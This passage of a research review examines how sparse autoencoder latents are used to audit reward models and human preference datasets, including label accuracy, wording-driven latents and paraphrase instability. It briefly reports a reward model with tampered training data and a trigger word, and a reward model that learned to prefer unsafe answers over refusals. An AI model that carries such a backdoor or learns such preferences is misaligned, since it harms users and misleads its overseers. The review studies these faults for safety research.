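Movva and colleagues score each label on 300 pairs of answers in which the latent is active. GPT-5-mini reads the label and marks which answer fits it better, with +1 for answer A, −1 for answer B and 0 for neither. The score is the correlation between these marks and the latent's activations. The average score is the 0.33 mentioned earlier, and an average of 19.6 of the 32 labels pass per dataset.

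A correlation of 0.33 is better than it sounds, because activations vary in size and the marks don't. With a typical spread of activations, even a label that always picked the right answer would reach only about 0.7 or 0.8. If the judge always picks one of the two answers and errs as often on strong activations as on weak ones, a correlation of 0.33 means that the label picks the right answer about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold for passing is lenient, though. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a label needs a correlation of only about 0.18, which means picking the right answer about 62% of the time.

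The score also leaves out every pair in which the latent is inactive, so it can't show how often the label applies but the latent doesn't activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that a latent's top examples don't show this either. They use language models to write new text with the same properties as those examples, then check how reliably the latent activates on it.

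On LMArena, the refusal latent is active in 16% of pairs, but when Movva and colleagues had a language model look for explicit refusals, it found them in only 8.8%. At least 45% of the pairs with an active latent therefore contain no explicit refusal, though many of them may contain hedging or a partial refusal. The 31-point loss is an average over all pairs with an active latent, so it isn't an estimate for explicit refusals alone.

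An auditor can avoid this problem by having a language model mark which answer fits the label, then using those marks in the regression instead of the activations. Movva and colleagues did this when they compared datasets. The regression then estimates the effect of fitting the label, which is the description people will read.

Three machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the WIMHF features that predicted preferences. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. But they judged whether each label's wording was clear and useful, and a wrong label can be both.

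*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of wrong labels. One latent in a Gemma model identified Italian places and topics almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. A latent for refusals could have the same limitation. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and narrows them using counterexamples that closely resemble the latent's own examples.

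### Latents that follow typical words

A label can fit its latent well in ordinary text and still name the wrong thing, because a behaviour and its usual wording occur together. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this for latents that seem to represent reasoning. The study also appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

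They chose the latents much as SparseRM and SAFER do, by comparing activations on two groups of text, here step-by-step reasoning and general web text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they examined the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two groups. They then took web text and inserted a few of the words that activated each latent most strongly. "Wait" and "let" are typical examples of such words in reasoning texts.

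The inserted words raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, 23% to 66% of candidates showed an effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention.

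Ma and colleagues gave 248 of the remaining latents a harder test. They used Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each latent detects. The model then wrote text that matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning, keeping the content but changing the style. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. In the paper's example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates a latent because it opens with "Okay, the biggest issue", which sounds like someone thinking aloud.

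The result of zero partly reflects how strict the test was. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so even a fairly good label might fail. Running the same test on latents for something simple, such as French text, would show how often such labels fail. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which their tests of single latents would miss.

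They offer a theory of why sparse training might favour wording. Suppose the internal state consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and the rest of the behaviour, which takes many forms and so spreads over $m$ other directions:

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction, and $g$ is random with an expected squared length of 1. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. With $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the cue keeps 80% of its size. With $m=100$, a typical coordinate of the rest is only 0.1, so most of them disappear. The expected share of the rest's squared length that survives is at most

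$$\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{2b},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. In this example $u$ is 2 and the limit is 5.4%. With 25 directions it would be 48%, and with 400 it would be less than 0.01%.

The theory leaves out how an autoencoder learns its dictionary. If it is roughly right, however, values will be hard to find, because most of them take many forms. An honest answer might correct the user or admit ignorance, and the wording can vary widely. A latent labelled "honesty" may well respond to the fixed phrase "I'm not sure" rather than to honesty in general.

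As Gerasimov and colleagues found with an untrained GPT-2, latents can get high label scores even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, the labels scored about equally well for both. When the researchers replaced each token's vector with new random noise each time the token appeared, the scores fell to near chance. The latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, which is easy to describe, so their labels may have been quite accurate.

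This matters more for SARM than for WIMHF, which uses latents only to measure differences between texts, because people read SARM's latents as an account of what the reward model has learned. Labelling the latents in the version of SARM with a random encoder would help show how much the convincing labels in the original prove.

### Whether the reward model uses the feature

An accurately labelled latent may have no effect on the reward. In the earlier example with lists and length, the model that uses only length scores the answer with a list higher in 90 of 100 pairs, but adding a list without changing the answer's length does not affect the score.

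Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study this gap between association and effect. If an intervention changes the internal state $h$ by $\Delta(h)$, its effect on the output $F$ is approximately

$$\alpha=\mathbb E\big[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\big],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ measures how fast the output changes in each direction. They prove that activations and outputs alone generally can't determine $\alpha$ when the intervention moves the state in a direction in which the observed prompts don't vary. The gradient supplies the missing information, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

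In experiments on four language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had an effect. Linear regressions on the activations were right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than random guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to the regressions because they used only the last token. They therefore predicted no change for latents that were active only on earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

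One example used a Gemma model and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first by association hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. The experiments didn't include reward models, but an auditor could do the same calculation with the reward as $F$.

SARM doesn't need a gradient, because its score is a weighted sum of latents. Multiplying the weight $w_i$ by $c$ changes the score by exactly $(c-1)w_iz_i$. When Zhang and colleagues edited the weight of a safety latent, the scores of answers that activated it were therefore certain to change. Their experiment tests which answers activate the latent.

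They chose the latent using the safety questions of one benchmark and tested it on another, RewardBench 2. The rise in the scores of safe answers is therefore fair evidence that the latent picks out such answers in new data. The scores of the comparison group hardly moved, but that group mixed unsafe answers with answers about mathematics and other subjects, so a moderate change among the unsafe answers could be hard to see.

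If a model has a small network after its latents, as SparseRM does, the auditor could remove each latent and measure the change in reward. Khera's sequential tests suit this task and give each latent an e-value, a running measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if removing the latent has no effect. To limit the FDR, the procedure applies the earlier selection rule for averaged knockoff weights to the e-values. At a target FDR of $\alpha$, each of the $k$ latents selected from $K$ must have an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$.

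Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 on a task in which the model must identify the person receiving something. At a target of 5%, six passed, so each had an e-value of at least $89/(0.05\times6)$, or about 297. Five of the six already had published descriptions that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data, but they test a different question, which is whether a latent carries information the others lack. In Khera's artificial task, where the true answers were known, the procedure made no false selections in ten runs, so it may be cautious and miss weak effects.

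The experiment with the largest practical effect changed the training data instead of a latent. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs that most strongly activated the refusal latent. In these pairs, users had usually chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A small Llama reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, up from 8.9% without the swaps. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy in other subjects did not clearly fall.

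The original model scored so far below chance that it must have learned to prefer unsafe answers, and the latent picked out pairs that taught it to. The latent's label could still be somewhat wrong, because the swaps work as long as most of the 1,000 pairs involve harmful requests. A search for phrases such as "I can't assist with that" might have found many of the same pairs, so the two methods are worth comparing. The repair was also incomplete, since SARM's smallest version, trained on different data, scored 84.9% on the same questions.

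### When rewording reverses the preference

A reward model may use a feature that every rerun selects and still reverse its preference when someone rewords the answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested four reward models with paraphrases and with added sentences that call an answer helpful or harmful. It also tested a trigger word on one model with tampered training data. On the safety data, a classifier that used autoencoder latents told paraphrased pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance when it used the model's raw internal states.

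The study then used the latents to train a correction to the reward. The correction restored the right preference in 21% to 82% of the paraphrased pairs, depending on the model and dataset, while at least 85% of the original pairs stayed correct. The study kept only pairs in which rewording reversed the preference, so these figures don't show how often that happens. The paraphrases are a fairer test than the added sentences, since a warning that an answer may be harmful arguably changes what the answer conveys.

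*reWordBench* (2025) shows more about how widespread the problem is. It measured how much accuracy reward models lost after changes to existing benchmark questions and answers. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for large and small models, and even natural changes in wording caused large drops.

Some reward models for mathematics also seem to make little use of the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) had one such model rank up to 32 candidate solutions to each problem, then rank them again after the input was changed. Removing the question altered the ranking less than any other change tested. It would therefore be doubtful to label anything such a model rewards "answers the question".

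A reward model's predicted preferences can be unstable even when its selected set of features is stable. Suppose a model gives 0.9 points for a closing offer of further help, and that feature is selected in all 100 half-samples. Answer A scores 1.9 with the offer and answer B scores 1.4, so the model predicts a 62% probability that people prefer A. If someone rewords the offer and the latent no longer responds, A's score falls to 1.0 and the probability falls to 40%.

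To measure stability under rewording, an auditor has to keep the model fixed and reword the answers, rather than refit the model on other pairs. It would also help to record each selected latent's activation before and after the rewording. If the latent labeled as refusal stops activating when "I'm sorry, but I can't" is changed to "That's something I won't do", its label is too broad.

### Why the annotators chose as they did

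Advice about environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points on Community Alignment, but the reason is uncertain. Movva and colleagues print three of the losing answers. Someone who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event was told to consider renting clothes or buying them second-hand, and someone building their first website got advice about web hosts that use renewable energy. Both answers put the environment ahead of the request. The third question was why remote work is growing, and sustainability is a possible reason for that, though probably not a main one.

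Irrelevance is therefore a likely explanation, but the annotators' attitudes may have contributed, since the effect also varied with their politics. To separate the two, an auditor could have a language model mark the prompts to which sustainability is relevant ($m=1$, otherwise 0) and fit

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\delta\,m z+\gamma\ell).$$

The effect is $\beta$ when the topic is irrelevant and $\beta+\delta$ when it is relevant. Suppose sustainability is relevant in 5% of the pairs where it comes up, and the answer that mentions it wins 55% of the time when it's relevant and 30% when it isn't, or 31% overall. Nearly every half-sample would give sustainability a negative coefficient, although people like the mention when it's relevant.

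WIMHF can't make this distinction because it computes the latents from the answers alone. The problem is hard to detect from its predictions, because including the prompt raised the average AUC by less than 0.01 in tests with full embeddings.

A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks how to save energy. Movva and colleagues see a similar risk in HH-RLHF, where uncertain or evasive answers lose 14 points. The annotators may simply have wanted help when help was possible, but a model could learn never to admit uncertainty.

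Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four latents active on the pair of answers. At least one latent matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive latents. If the active latents also had a 33.3% chance of matching by accident, then about 41% of the explanations had a match that was not accidental, since $(0.604-0.333)/(1-0.333)=0.41$.

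That is probably too high, because active latents share the pair's subject matter and so are more likely to match by accident. A stricter test would use latents that are active on the pair but don't predict choices.

The judge also had instructions to ignore direction, so a latent for not discussing AI would match an annotator who enjoyed the discussion of AI. In one of the printed matches, an annotator loved the idea of a bohemian quarter, and the matching latent was for off-the-beaten-path suggestions, which lower the win rate by seven points overall. The 60.4% therefore shows that the latents often cover what people mention, but not that the effects go in the same direction as people's stated reasons. People also don't always know their reasons, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977.

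People may also care about traits that aren't on the list, because a dataset can reveal a preference only on traits that differ between the paired answers. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. So factual accuracy had little chance of appearing on any WIMHF list, however much the annotators cared about it.

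### A tool for finding faults or an account of values

People who use sparse features as a practical tool can accept most of these objections. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature causes no one's preference. A developer would want to know about the losses for sustainability before training, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find real faults in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent for ungrammatical text on a standard dataset of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Where the latent and the labels differed, many of the sentences really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. In another dataset, a latent that responded to punctuation separated human-written from AI-written texts, because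 the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop. In Movva and colleagues' tests on artificial data, HypotheSAEs recovered the planted hypotheses better than other methods did.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues found both dataset faults with ordinary logistic regression on the internal states. Across 113 datasets, adding autoencoder latents to their other methods didn't improve predictions on average. The latents are convenient because they split a dataset into many separate patterns, often with labels already available. The evidence supports using them to find faults but doesn't show that other methods would miss those faults.

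The main objection is that a feature can correlate reproducibly with people's choices without being something they value. If people value something, they should generally keep choosing it when the topic or wording changes. Refitting the model on half-samples can't test this, because each half-sample contains the same kind of off-topic advice about sustainability. More data of the same kind only make the misleading estimate more precise. At a win rate of 31%, the standard error falls from about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 pairs to about 0.15 with 100,000.

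The evidence for this objection is strongest for abstract labels such as "reasoning" and "ethical considerations", and for attitudes inferred from topics. It is much weaker for formatting. Anyone can check the label by looking for a list in the response, and there is no deeper behaviour that the latent could fail to capture. One Community Alignment annotator wrote that the list format made a bike route easier to read. Many of these annotators plausibly like lists because lists help them read, though some prefer paragraphs.

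Even a correct explanation of what people value doesn't settle what a developer should train on. LMArena users who voted against a chatbot for refusing a request probably did want the content, but Movva and colleagues reversed those votes anyway. They identified the preference from the list, but relied on their own judgement to decide that a reward model shouldn't learn it. Applying the same reversals to LMArena's ratings moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points.

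For sustainability, an experiment could settle the question. Annotators would compare two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they include advice about the environment. The advice would be relevant to some prompts and not to others, and it would be worded in several ways. If annotators favor the version with the advice where it's relevant and the version without it elsewhere, they care about relevance. If they favor the version without it everywhere, whatever the wording, they probably dislike the advice itself. With 400 pairs for each kind of prompt, the margin of error on each preference rate would be about five percentage points.
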